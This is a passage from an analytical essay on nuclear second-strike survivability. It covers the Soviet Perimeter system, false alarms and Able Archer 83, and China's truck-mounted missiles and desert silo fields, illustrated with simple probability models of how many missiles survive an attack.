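The rockets also bypassed the people in between. Beudot, again following Hoffman, notes that in earlier exercises many Soviet officers who received a launch order tried to call headquarters to check that it was real. In a war, this would have delayed or prevented retaliation. But such doubts could also help catch errors. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about 30 missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and Podvig reports that staff at all but one recognized it as a mistake. With Perimeter, far fewer people could have noticed an error.

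### Whether a machine could give the order

Yarynich and Hoffman both describe Perimeter as less automatic than its nickname, the Dead Hand, suggests. Its sensors supplied evidence, but officers in a bunker decided whether to fire the Soviet arsenal. Yarynich called those officers a "last layer of sanity" and thought they might refuse, since there would be little point in firing once half the world lay in ruins. Hoffman was less sure, because a well-drilled crew would naturally push the button once it had completed its checklist.

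The people whom Hines and colleagues interviewed contradicted one another. In 1992 Korobushin said that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the launch of the command rockets without anyone pushing a button, and that the system was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis. But Viktor Surikov, the former deputy director of a missile research institute, said in 1993 that he and his staff had designed this automatic trigger and that the Soviet Union never built it. According to Surikov, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

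Danilevich's account is closer to Surikov's. He recalled the idea of a fully automatic system but said that his colleagues had rejected it because it might start a nuclear war by accident. When the interviewer pointed out that in the American system someone had to push a button to launch the rocket, Danilevich agreed and said that the automatic part was the transmission of the signal. This may account for some of the confusion, since a system that relays an order automatically can still depend on a person to give it.

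Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, leave open whether the trigger was deployed, noting that several interviewees said it was. Podvig has better evidence because he uses Soviet documents as well as memories. This evidence shows that in the 1980s officials discussed an automatic mode that the Soviet Union would have switched on in a period of danger, and that it would have told its adversary. Too few leaders supported the idea, and the command system never operated that way.

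Podvig cautions that no outsider knows how much freedom the bunker crew had. Ryabikhin mentions unconfirmed reports that Perimeter's core is artificial intelligence software, but notes that most public information about the system is rumour. A Russian commander confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was still on duty, but did not describe how it worked. On the present evidence, Soviet designers proposed a fully automatic Dead Hand, their superiors refused it, and the version with a human crew went into service.

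### Buying time to check a warning

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who believes he has ten minutes to live, and that nobody can retaliate after his death, has a strong reason to fire on a warning that might be false. If he knows others can retaliate, he can wait to find out whether the warning is true. Nicholas Thompson, a journalist who interviewed Yarynich, argued in an American radio conversation published by KPBS (2009) that the Soviet Union built Perimeter largely to restrain itself, and that the system made everyone safer.

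A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let F be the cost of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, R the value that the leader places on retaliating if the attack is real, and d the chance that waiting would make retaliation impossible. Firing at once looks worthwhile only if the probability that the alarm is real is greater than

F / (F + dR)

Suppose that F and R are equal. If waiting carries a 90 percent chance of losing the ability to retaliate, the leader would fire on any alarm he thought more than 53 percent likely to be real. If Perimeter cuts that chance to 10 percent, the threshold rises to about 91 percent. These figures are invented, and a leader who saw no value in revenge would never fire. But the argument holds even if Perimeter is imperfect, as long as it is reliable enough to make waiting acceptable to the leader.

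It is less clear how much pressure Soviet leaders were under to launch early. Podvig holds that the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning. Its forces needed to hit only a fairly small set of targets in retaliation, so it could lose most of its missiles and still retaliate, and did not have to fire them before they were destroyed. If he is right, Soviet leaders already planned to wait, and Perimeter kept that plan workable as decapitation became easier. Korobushin, however, said his main aim was a system that could fire as soon as it detected an attack. If his account is right, Perimeter gave leaders an alternative to a very dangerous plan.

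Because Perimeter was secret, it could not have deterred an American leader who was considering a decapitation strike in 1985. George Shultz, the American secretary of state when the system entered service, had not known about it. The 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* illustrates the same problem, with a doomsday machine that the Soviet Union builds but does not announce. The National Interest's *Russia's "Dead Hand" Nuclear Doomsday Weapon is Back* (2018) describes the secrecy as a curiosity of the system.

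Thompson offers several explanations for the secrecy. The Soviet government was so secretive that it did not even tell its own arms negotiators. Publicity might have helped the Americans find, trick or disable the system. And if its main purpose was to calm Soviet leaders, the Americans didn't need to know. This last explanation is incomplete, because a system can both reassure its owner and warn its enemy. The United States openly kept an airborne command post flying for much of the Cold War. The Soviet officials who wanted to announce the activation of an automatic mode evidently saw the value of a warning too.

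Keeping Perimeter secret probably did limited harm, because the rest of the Soviet deterrent was visible. American leaders could count the submarines and silos, and they could not be sure that killing a few leaders in Moscow would prevent retaliation.

### Mobile missiles, bunkers and faster launch

Besides building Perimeter, the Soviet Union hardened its silos and equipment so that a missile could still launch after warheads hit neighbouring silos. It also added command posts. Danilevich listed separate centres for the General Staff, the rocket forces, the air force, the navy and the army, any of which could send the launch order. The most heavily protected were deep underground. By Beudot's account, they included a Perimeter bunker in the Ural Mountains.

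The most visible investment was in mobile missiles. The SS-20 replaced older weapons that mostly stood at fixed sites and took about two hours to prepare. It travelled on a large truck, could fire within minutes and carried three warheads. The Soviet Union eventually deployed 441 SS-20s. In 1985 it began deploying the SS-25, a truck-mounted missile that could reach the United States, and later put another intercontinental missile on trains.

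Soviet planners did not expect most of these launchers to survive. Podvig cites a document in which the military assumed that about 15 percent would escape an attack and that the survivors could destroy 80 targets in the United States. If each survivor carried one warhead and hit one target, the force before the attack would have been about 530 launchers. Danilevich likewise thought a reserve of a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough. He called the SS-25 unwieldy, hard to control and dependent on special roads.

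The SS-20 also shows how a protective measure can backfire, because it helped bring about the threat of decapitation that Perimeter had to guard against. Its mobility made it hard to destroy, but its range and three warheads made it a new threat to every capital in Western Europe. In Danilevich's words, the Soviet Union could at once "hold all of Europe hostage". West Germany and Britain pressed for a response, and NATO chose Pershing II and the cruise missiles. Danilevich admitted that the General Staff had not foreseen this response and that Pershing II made it rethink the original decision. Maloney finds no sign that the SS-20 came from a careful strategy. Designers built it largely because the Soviet system kept producing missiles, and the military worked out its purpose later.

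The Soviet Union also prepared to launch sooner. In the early 1980s it began moving from riding out a whole attack to firing while the attack was still under way. Writers disagree about the meaning of the Russian term for this, *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*, roughly "a retaliatory strike that meets the attack". Podvig takes it to mean a launch after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet soil but before the last, and calls it launch from under attack. Korobushin used the term to describe a launch after radar had confirmed the incoming missiles, which would be launch on warning.

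Podvig's reading fits the country's geography better. Soviet radars stood on or near Soviet territory and detected incoming missiles late, and the new satellites did not add much time for a decision. But Korobushin ran the control systems, and the forces he helped design could apparently have launched on warning on the leaders' orders, even if the approved procedure was to wait for an explosion.

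### Operation RYAN

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, began a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. It called the effort RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. Officers in Western capitals watched for things like lights on late in government ministries and unusual blood drives. The West learned of RYAN from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for British intelligence. As Maloney notes, the public heard about it only around 1991, after Gordievsky and the historian Christopher Andrew published their account and some of the KGB's instructions.

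RYAN cost far less than a new missile force, and it addressed a weakness that satellites could not. A warning days before an attack would have given the Soviet Union time to disperse mobile missiles, send submarines to sea and activate backup command posts, but it could equally have prompted a pre-emptive Soviet strike.

The operation also tended to produce its own warnings. Officers abroad had orders to report suspicious signs whether or not they believed in them, and headquarters could then read the reports as evidence of danger. Gordievsky said that many of his colleagues in London were less worried than Moscow but did not want to say so. Kataev's department in the Central Committee treated the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night.

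### Plans to strike first

NATO announced its decision to deploy the Pershing II four years before the first one arrived, which gave Soviet leaders who feared the missile time to act. They used the time to negotiate, to run a propaganda campaign against the deployment and to build up their own forces. Soviet military intelligence also formed a special unit, based in Hungary, to hunt down Pershing IIs and their crews once a war had begun. Maloney's evidence that the unit existed before the missiles arrived shows how seriously Moscow took them.

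None of the Soviet officers in the BDM interviews described a plan to start a war because the balance was getting worse. Danilevich insisted that the General Staff never thought of a first strike in a practical sense, although in theory there were "mountains of plans". He said that Vladimir Tolubko, a commander of the rocket forces, made speeches in favour of a first strike, but that nobody took him seriously.

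Surikov maintained that pre-emption was the basic Soviet posture, because people who really understood the missiles and communications did not trust them to work after an American attack. General Matvei Burlakov, who had commanded Soviet troops in Germany, said in 2005 that the plan was to strike first once tensions began to rise. Even Danilevich, in a different interview, said that planners in the 1970s had prepared a first strike because whoever struck first would win. According to Burr and Savranskaya, pre-emption was never official doctrine but remained an option until Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, renounced it in 1980. Alexei Kosygin, his prime minister, had forbidden officials even to discuss it.

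These statements are easier to reconcile if most of the plans assumed an American attack was coming. Burr and Savranskaya note that Soviet and Warsaw Pact strategy consistently expected the United States to prepare for nuclear use first. Striking on that assumption would have been pre-emption, not preventive war. American plans included a similar option, so each side had some reason to fear the other.

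Soviet studies of nuclear war gave leaders little reason to choose one. In a 1972 exercise, the General Staff told them that an American first strike would kill 80 million people and destroy 85 percent of Soviet industry. When Brezhnev had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads, his hand shook, and he asked several times whether it was really an exercise. Danilevich recalled that planners later artificially lowered the damage estimates to make nuclear war seem more bearable. By the 1980s, planners had concluded that even if a Soviet first strike destroyed 80 percent of American forces, the rest could still destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning state.

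This evidence needs caution because retired officers talking to Americans after the Cold War had reasons to present their side as defensive, and Russia has kept most of the relevant archives closed. A secret proposal for preventive war like the American one of 1954 could still turn up. But these witnesses discussed embarrassing subjects, including pre-emption, faked calculations and a trembling leader, and they freely contradicted each other. If the General Staff had seriously considered preventive war, one of them would probably have mentioned it.

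The absence of such a plan is more striking if, as the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long argued in a 2017 article, Soviet leaders were not confident of keeping a secure second strike and took American advances in counterforce very seriously. Podvig thinks that the Soviet Union had considerable confidence in its surviving missiles, at least in the 1970s. Both views may be right if they describe different years, or if Soviet leaders thought they had enough weapons at the time but doubted they would have enough in ten years. If Green and Long are right, Soviet leaders had the fear that is supposed to cause preventive war and still spent their money on protection.

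### The false alarm of September 1983

Protecting the arsenal did nothing to prevent false alarms. On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite indicated a missile launch from the United States, and within minutes the computer showed several. The satellite system had been in formal service for less than a year. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at its command centre, had his crew check the equipment, and they found no fault. But the visual display did not confirm the launches, and Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

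He had three reasons: a surprise attack seemed unlikely to him even in such a tense year, a real one would have involved far more than a handful of missiles, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. An investigation later found that the system's software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting conditions.

Podvig admires Petrov's judgment but thinks the popular story that Petrov saved the world exaggerates the danger. Three higher command centres would also have assessed the alarm, and their officers knew the system's faults as well as Petrov did. Even if they had all believed it, the leaders would at most have issued the preliminary command and then waited for nuclear explosions, which would not have come.

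Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, place the alarm in a period of high tension over Pershing II and a coming NATO exercise. In such a period, the preliminary command would have been a serious step. Perimeter was not yet in service in 1983, but two years later the same command could have given a reserve bunker the authority to launch. A false alarm could then have met the first of the three conditions for launch. It would still not have been enough to start a war, because the crew also needed evidence of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with Moscow.

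Similar errors had happened before. In January 1978 the commander of a radar station in the Far East ran a training program to impress a visiting party official and forgot to tell his superiors. Screens in Moscow showed a missile attack from China until a higher headquarters cancelled the alarm, about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 the system treated the path of an American missile used for calibration as a real attack. Neither error started the launch procedure.

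### The dispute over Able Archer 83

In November 1983, just before the first Pershing IIs arrived, NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer 83, in which staff officers practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Some historians believe that Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack, and they compare the danger to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Others think the alarm was mainly part of the Soviet campaign to stop the new missiles.

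American officials disagreed as well. An intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, re-examined the evidence and decided that the fear had probably been real. It thought the United States might have unknowingly put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

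Maloney points out that nobody has yet produced evidence that Soviet forces reached the readiness needed for a massive first strike that month. This counts against the most alarming versions of the story. But it does not settle what Soviet leaders believed, because a frightened government might have kept its forces quiet to avoid provoking an attack.

He suggests that the next few years may have been more dangerous than the exercise. Between 1983 and 1987 Soviet nuclear forces had a series of accidents and other incidents, which historians have studied far less than American ones. Soviet leaders had responded to their fear by keeping more weapons moving and more of them ready to fire, which created more opportunities for tired crews to make mistakes and faulty equipment to fail.

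## China: mobile missiles, silo fields and the fear of a disarming strike

For about forty years after its first nuclear test in 1964, China had an arsenal that a superpower might have destroyed in a single attack. In the mid-2000s it began putting long-range missiles on trucks to make them harder to destroy. In March 2020 it started digging silos in its northern deserts, and by 2026 it had built or begun about 350 new silos, more than Russia has.

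The evidence on China is thinner than on the United States or the Soviet Union. China has never published the size of its arsenal and has barely acknowledged the silo fields. Outsiders rely on satellite photographs, American intelligence, and articles by Chinese officers and academics, who may not know what their leaders have decided.

### Decades of accepted vulnerability

China had about 75 warheads in 1975, according to later estimates. The DF-5, its first missile that could reach the continental United States, entered service in 1981. It was based in silos, and its liquid fuel made it slow to prepare for launch. Ten years later, only four were operational. China's first missile submarine had so many faults that it never went on a deterrent patrol.

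China also kept its warheads apart from its missiles. This made an accidental or unauthorized launch very unlikely but meant any retaliation would be slow. The Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, a summary of a talk by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, describes a philosophy that put political control ahead of survivability.

Poverty explains only some of this. The political scientists Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), argue that Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping believed a small number of weapons would deter any enemy. Both wanted to be able to retaliate after an attack, but neither worked out what forces that would require. Politics kept the armed forces from doing so either.

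In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu thinks Chinese leaders set themselves an easier test, "first strike uncertainty", meaning that an attacker cannot be confident of destroying all of China's nuclear weapons. That doubt has to be large enough to deter, and in 1969 it was too small to stop the Soviet Union from threatening China with nuclear attack. By Wu's account, Washington and Moscow began to credit China with some ability to retaliate only in the mid-1970s, after it deployed the intermediate-range DF-3 missile. Chinese leaders were not confident of that ability until the mid-1980s.

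### Wu's survivability estimates

Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to simulate a Soviet first strike on China in 1984 and American first strikes in 2000 and 2010. He tests whether China could have retaliated at all, which for the American strikes means delivering at least one warhead. In every case he finds that retaliation was "far from assured". China was especially vulnerable in 2000, when it had no long-range missiles on trucks, and having the first of those missiles by 2010 still did not assure retaliation.

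A rough calculation, with invented inputs rather than Wu's, shows why the early force looked so weak. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 18 silos, and each warhead has an 85 percent chance of destroying its target. A given silo then survives with probability 0.15², or about 2 percent. The chance that at least one of the 18 survives is

1 − (1 − 0.0225)^18 = 34 percent

Any model like this depends on assumptions about how accurate the attacker is, how many mobile launchers it can find, and whether the defender is on alert. An attack without warning would do far more damage than one after weeks of tension, which would give China time to disperse its launchers and fit their warheads.

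Wu concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. China's behaviour fits this conclusion, but the absence of an attack does not show that the standard was high enough, because the United States had little reason to attack China in 2000, whatever a strike's chance of success.

### Trucks and submarines

China deployed its first truck-mounted long-range missiles in 2006. They burn solid fuel, which stays in the missile, so a crew can fire soon after stopping. The deployment dates below come from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), part of a series by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear forces.

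| Missile | Deployed | Basing | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-5A | 1981 | Silo | 12,000 km |
| DF-31 | 2006 | Truck | 7,200 km |
| DF-31A | 2007 | Truck | 11,200 km |
| JL-2 | 2016 | Submarine | About 7,200 km |
| DF-31AG | 2018 | Truck with better off-road ability | 11,200 km |
| DF-41 | 2020 | Truck | 12,000 km |
| JL-3 | 2022 | Submarine | About 10,000 km |

The original DF-31 could not reach the continental United States from its bases, so the DF-31A of 2007 mattered more for deterring Washington. By 2025 China had about 124 trucks carrying long-range missiles.

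Submarines are the safest part of the American and British nuclear forces, but they have contributed less to China's deterrent. China has six Type 094 submarines, the first of which were about a hundred times louder than the quietest American and Russian boats. In a war, China would probably keep them in the South China Sea or the Bohai Sea, where its own ships and aircraft could guard them. Even the newer JL-3 missile cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, and it can reach only the north-west from the Bohai.

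The Pentagon has described China's submarine patrols as "near-continuous" since 2021. But *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that satellite images showed four of the six submarines at their base on Hainan Island and the other two at a shipyard on 8 March 2026. Some Chinese scholars have suggested using these submarines only for training. China is working on a quieter type, but it is apparently behind schedule.

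### What Chinese strategists feared

In *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), the political scientists Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel examined Chinese military and academic writing to find out why China still felt exposed after it had put missiles on trucks. They describe worries about American missile defences, precise conventional weapons, and the surveillance systems that would guide those weapons to their targets. Each makes the others more dangerous, because surveillance finds the launchers, precise weapons destroy most of them, and defences then have to stop only the few remaining missiles.

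Precise conventional weapons are a problem for China because it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. If conventional American cruise missiles destroyed its nuclear forces, China would have to accept the loss or break its promise. Chinese officials have said privately that they reserve the right to use nuclear weapons in that case.

Worry about the trucks that carry China's missiles dates back to at least 2009, when the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, summarised an article by two Chinese specialists, Li Bin and Nie Hongyi (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2009). They pointed out that American submarines could fire from waters near China, and that a shorter flight would leave a truck less time to move. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could get 20 kilometres away during a 30-minute flight, so the attacker would have to cover about 1,260 square kilometres.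 In a 15-minute flight it could get only 10 kilometres away, which reduces the area to about 310 square kilometres. If one warhead wrecks any truck within three kilometres, the number of warheads needed for each truck falls from at least 44 to about 11.

Li and Nie also thought the American missile defence system, though small, could make Chinese leaders doubt their deterrent, because few Chinese missiles would survive a massive attack. They recommended cheap countermeasures.

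American policy did little to calm these fears. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) finds that Chinese authors want what they call asymmetric strategic stability, in which one side is much stronger but neither can prevent the other from retaliating. The United States has long refused to say that it accepts such a relationship with China. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote Chinese experts who found it suspicious that Washington could not answer the simple question of whether it does. Glaser and Fetter themselves argued that the United States should not try to keep the ability to limit damage from a Chinese strike.

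China had two more worries shortly before it began digging the silos. In 2019 the United States left the treaty that had banned its land-based intermediate-range missiles, so it could now put such missiles in Asia. It was also fitting a low-yield warhead to some submarine missiles. Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Trøan argued in a 2023 article that Chinese strategists had come to fear limited American nuclear strikes in a war over Taiwan. These strategists expected the United States to compensate for China's growing conventional strength by relying more on nuclear weapons.

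Chinese authors have an interest in blaming the United States, and Beijing can use their articles to send a message abroad. But the same worries have appeared for many years, including in technical journals that few foreigners read, and the Pentagon has acknowledged that China holds them.

### Three fields in the desert

In the summer of 2021, independent researchers found three fields of new missile silos in commercial satellite images. The Yumen field in Gansu province has 120 silos, the Hami field in Xinjiang has 110, and the Yulin field in Inner Mongolia has 90. China is also increasing the number of silos for its old liquid-fuelled DF-5 missile from 18 to 48. Kristensen and colleagues call this silo construction and the new bases for truck-mounted missiles the largest expansion of the Chinese arsenal ever.

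Chinese specialists discussed silos before China built its silo fields, even though fixed missiles seem a strange choice for a country afraid of precise weapons. In 2018 and 2019, researchers associated with the engineering university of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, debated how to protect them. Some preferred mobility, while others wanted a mixture of trucks, trains and silos, and urged the government to build silos faster. A 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University said that mobile missiles should remain the main effort but that silos would complement them.

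These articles show that the people closest to the missiles were concerned about protecting them. The articles may not explain the decision, because the leadership could have made it before some of them were published.

### Why a fixed silo can help

The attacker knows where the silos are, so the missiles depend on the number of silos for protection. The example applies the survivors formula from the first section, again assuming two attacking warheads per silo, an 85 percent kill probability, and one single-warhead missile in each silo. The last row also assumes a missile defence that stops 70 percent of the surviving missiles.

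| | 20 silos | 320 silos |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads the attacker uses | 40 | 640 |
| Expected surviving missiles | 0.45 | About 7 |
| Chance that at least one survives | 37 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| Chance that at least one gets past the defence | 13 percent | 89 percent |

About 2 percent of the missiles survive in both columns. But seven surviving missiles could destroy seven American cities, whereas an average of 0.45 surviving missiles means that the attacker would more often than not face no retaliation from the silos.

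The attacker would also need sixteen times as many warheads, 640 in all. The New START treaty with Russia limited the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, so the attack would have used about two-fifths of the permitted force. An American president would also want to hold many warheads back to deter Russia.

Each warhead an attacker aims at a silo leaves one fewer to use against missile trucks. Suppose the attacker can spare 1,000 warheads for China, aims two at each silo, and needs 11 to cover the area around each truck. If China has 20 silos, the attacker has 960 warheads left, enough for 87 trucks, but if China has 320 silos, it has 360 left, enough for 32.

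Trucks protect missiles better than silos do as long as the attacker cannot find them all. If it locates 90 percent of 124 trucks and aims two warheads at each with the same kill probability, about 15 trucks survive, compared with about seven of the 320 silos. If it locates every truck, only about three survive. The silos are therefore insurance against surveillance good enough to find every truck.

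The silo fields are also deeper inside China than nearly all its other long-range missile bases, and American conventional cruise missiles cannot reach them. The silos are about three kilometres apart, which makes it hard for one warhead to destroy two. To disarm China, the United States would have to explode hundreds of nuclear weapons on Chinese soil, and a nuclear response would then not break China's promise of no first use.

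As with Minuteman, shared errors would make the result less predictable than these figures suggest.

### Empty silos

China has not filled all the silos and may never do so. Empty silos still protect the full ones if the attacker cannot tell them apart. The United States considered a similar scheme for the MX missile in the 1970s.

Suppose 100 of the 320 silos hold missiles. If an attacker knows which ones, it can aim two warheads at each, using 200 in all, and about two missiles will survive. An attacker that doesn't know needs 640 warheads for the same result, because it has to aim two at every silo. If it has only 200, its best option is to send one warhead to each of 200 silos chosen at random, and about 47 missiles will survive.

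Empty silos can draw warheads away from loaded ones only if China hides which silos it has loaded. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading, so China can apparently hide it from commercial satellites. But the American government says it knows roughly how many silos are loaded. It may also know which ones, in which case the empty silos would absorb few warheads.

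Some of the silos may not have worked. In early 2024 American intelligence reported that corruption had left China with silo lids that did not open properly. That April and May, structures covered more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably so that workers could repair or replace the lids. A silo with a jammed lid still uses up the attacker's warheads, but its missile cannot be launched in retaliation.

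### Launch on warning

If China fired before the American warheads landed, they would hit empty holes. Suppose 100 missiles are ready, and there is a 60 percent chance that the warning arrives and leaders act on it in time. The expected number of missiles available for retaliation is

100 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.0225) ≈ 61

That compares with about two if China waits. Even a fairly unreliable warning system would therefore protect these missiles much better than concrete does. But relying on warning risks a mistaken launch, a danger that Soviet false alarms had already shown.

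The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) judges that China is working towards this ability, which Chinese writers call an early warning counterstrike. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Ground radars could then confirm the attack. In December 2024 China fired several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as it would have to in a real counterstrike.

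A missile from the United States takes about half an hour to reach China, so Chinese leaders might have 20 minutes or more to decide. A missile from a submarine 3,000 kilometres away would arrive in about 13 minutes, by the approximation used for Pershing II, leaving leaders nine or ten minutes after the alert.

People disagree about whether launch on warning would break China's promise of no first use. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China's Nuclear Forces Feeling U.S. Pressure* quotes a Chinese military text which says that firing after confirming an incoming nuclear attack would be consistent with China's policy. Some Chinese officials have said publicly that it would be inconsistent with the policy. In 2015, Cunningham and Fravel saw launch on warning as one way China might respond to American pressure, and they classed it as a first-use posture.

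China may also be unable to launch on warning in peacetime. Kristensen and colleagues believe that it still stores nearly all its warheads away from its launchers, and a missile without a warhead cannot be used to retaliate within 20 minutes. Xi Jinping has removed many senior officers of the Rocket Force for corruption, which makes him less likely to trust the force with armed missiles in peacetime. The warning system would therefore matter most in a crisis, after China had fitted the warheads. Kristensen and colleagues think the exercises and satellites are consistent with that more limited plan and do not prove that China has adopted launch on warning.

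### The figures in 2026

| | Department of Defense, December 2025 | Kristensen and colleagues, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads | Low 600s through 2024 | About 620 |
| Launchers for long-range land-based missiles | 550 | 475 |
| Loaded silos in the three fields | Probably more than 100 | Unconfirmed by satellite images |
| Outlook for 2030 | Over 1,000 warheads | About 1,000 possible with existing material |

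Kristensen and colleagues' warhead total depends partly on the Pentagon's. They can reach a figure above 600 from the forces they can see only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. They accept that China has probably made warheads for missiles it is still deploying, partly because of the Pentagon's figure.

Korda (2026) suggests in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the claim about loaded silos may come from human sources or intercepted communications, which would explain why outside researchers cannot check it.

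American forecasts of China's nuclear stockpile have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it predicted over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's 2020 count was in the low 200s. In its 2020 report, the Pentagon expected that stockpile to double within a decade, but it roughly tripled in four years. In 2022 the department projected 1,500 warheads by 2035, a figure it has not repeated. Schneider (2026) argues in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* that the official numbers are still too low.

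### The dispute over motive

Hiim, Fravel and Trøan see the expansion mainly as an effort to secure a second strike against improved American weapons and defences. China had these fears before it expanded its arsenal, and the new forces address them fairly well. An attacker must spend warheads on the silos, trucks and tunnels make missiles harder to track, and more missiles can overwhelm defences. Chinese leaders have not announced a new strategy and still say they keep their arsenal at the minimum level national security requires.

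This explanation doesn't easily account for the scale of the buildup. In 2015 Cunningham and Fravel expected China to keep its existing strategy and expand its forces modestly. They identified the right pressures but underestimated the expansion, which came to include 320 silos in three fields. China has also never said how large its "minimum" is, so almost any arsenal would be consistent with its official policy.

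Some of the new weapons would not survive an attack well. The DF-5 takes longer to prepare for launch than a solid-fuelled missile, and the submarines are noisy. The DF-5 makes more sense as an answer to missile defence, because one version carries up to five warheads. China's nuclear bombers are harder to explain as protection against the United States, because they cannot reach its mainland without refuelling.

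A second group of analysts thinks China wants more freedom to use its conventional forces. If the United States could not threaten nuclear war without risking its own cities, it might stay out of a war over Taiwan. The Department of Defense writes that China probably wants its nuclear forces to limit outside involvement in a conventional conflict, as well as to deter a nuclear attack. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, the analyst John Culver says China believes it gave in to "nuclear blackmail" at least three times and has decided not to do so again.

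Culver's point could support either side. China needs a survivable arsenal to resist nuclear threats, and the same arsenal would shield it if it attacked Taiwan. Defense Priorities (2022), an American think tank that favours military restraint, combines the two by arguing that China wants a secure second strike so that Washington cannot coerce it, especially over Taiwan. Whether this counts as defence depends on who would be trying to change the situation in Taiwan, which cannot be inferred from the missiles.

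Several senior American officers have gone further and said that China wants to match or overtake the United States. The numbers do not support this so far. The American stockpile is about 3,700 warheads, and even 1,500 Chinese warheads would be less than half that. When reminded of the gap in 2021, the deputy head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, replied that the comparison was not purely about numbers and stressed how many weapons each side had ready for use.

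Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, puts more weight on politics. In a 2024 study he argued that Chinese leaders see a larger arsenal as a way to make the United States accept China's rise and treat it with respect. On this view, leaders believed that a stronger country should have stronger nuclear forces, and the armed forces supplied them without any military planner having to calculate that China needed 320 silos.

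Zhao's explanation accounts for the bombers and the lack of a stated target, but it is hard to test because such a broad belief could justify an arsenal of almost any size. A 2023 study for the US National Defense University by David Logan and Phillip Saunders found support for several motives, including a secure second strike, prestige, and a shield for conventional operations. Kristensen and colleagues also doubt that a single cause explains the silos.

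China probably developed truck-mounted missiles mainly for survivability, at a time when its arsenal was small and its leaders still seemed content to keep it small. Survivability explains less of the whole expansion since 2020. The technical fears may explain why China wanted more protection, and the political motives Zhao describes may explain why it built so much.

### Evidence that would separate the motives

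Plutonium production is the best indicator of whether China seeks parity with the United States or only a secure second strike. China's existing plutonium might support about 1,000 warheads, but a much larger arsenal would require new production. Two reactors under construction at Xiapu could supply about 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year if they work as planned, enough for about 80 warheads at an assumed four kilograms each. At that rate, China would need more than 30 years to get from 1,000 warheads to the present American total. The case that China seeks parity would be much stronger if it built several more reactors and new warhead factories. If the stockpile levelled off near 1,000, the pursuit of a secure second strike would be the better explanation.

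The types of weapon China builds would also help show its purpose. A second-strike force needs missiles that survive, reach American cities and get past defences, while a force for coercion in Asia would need accurate short-range weapons with small warheads. The Pentagon says that China is probably seeking warheads below 10 kilotons, and that two existing missiles could carry them, the truck-mounted DF-26 and one launched from a bomber. China has about 300 DF-26 launchers, but most probably have conventional missions. A large number of low-yield warheads, along with exercises in using them first, would support the coercive reading. A small number might only be a response to the American low-yield warhead.

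Launch on warning would reveal less, because a frightened state and an ambitious one could both want it.

American restraint would test China's motives more directly. If the United States limited its missile defences or accepted mutual vulnerability and China then slowed its construction, survivability would look like the main motive. If China kept building at the same pace, prestige or coercion would look more likely. Nobody has run this test, and China suspended its nuclear arms talks with the United States in 2024.

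The best evidence of China's motives would be records of its leaders' discussions around 2019. The American documents from 1954 show officials debating preventive war and explaining why they rejected it, but no comparable Chinese records have emerged. Even a strong argument about China's motives therefore has to rely on inference from what it built.

### The American reaction

The build-up alarmed Washington even before anyone had found the silos. Talmadge (2019) judged in *China and Nuclear Weapons* that China's improvements seemed largely intended to make its small arsenal survivable, but were still causing anxiety among American officials. A more survivable Chinese force meant the United States could no longer hope to limit the damage from a nuclear war.

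Wu (2013) observed in *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations* that Chinese scholars mostly saw survivable weapons as good for stability, while most Western scholars worried that new Chinese forces would make a crisis more likely to escalate.

After 2021 the tone became much sharper. Frank Kendall, then the secretary of the US Air Force, said that China might acquire a "de facto first-strike capability" if it kept adding long-range missiles. China is very unlikely to have that capability with anything close to its present force. It would have to destroy hundreds of American silos and several submarines at sea, and 1,000 warheads would not enable it to find the submarines.

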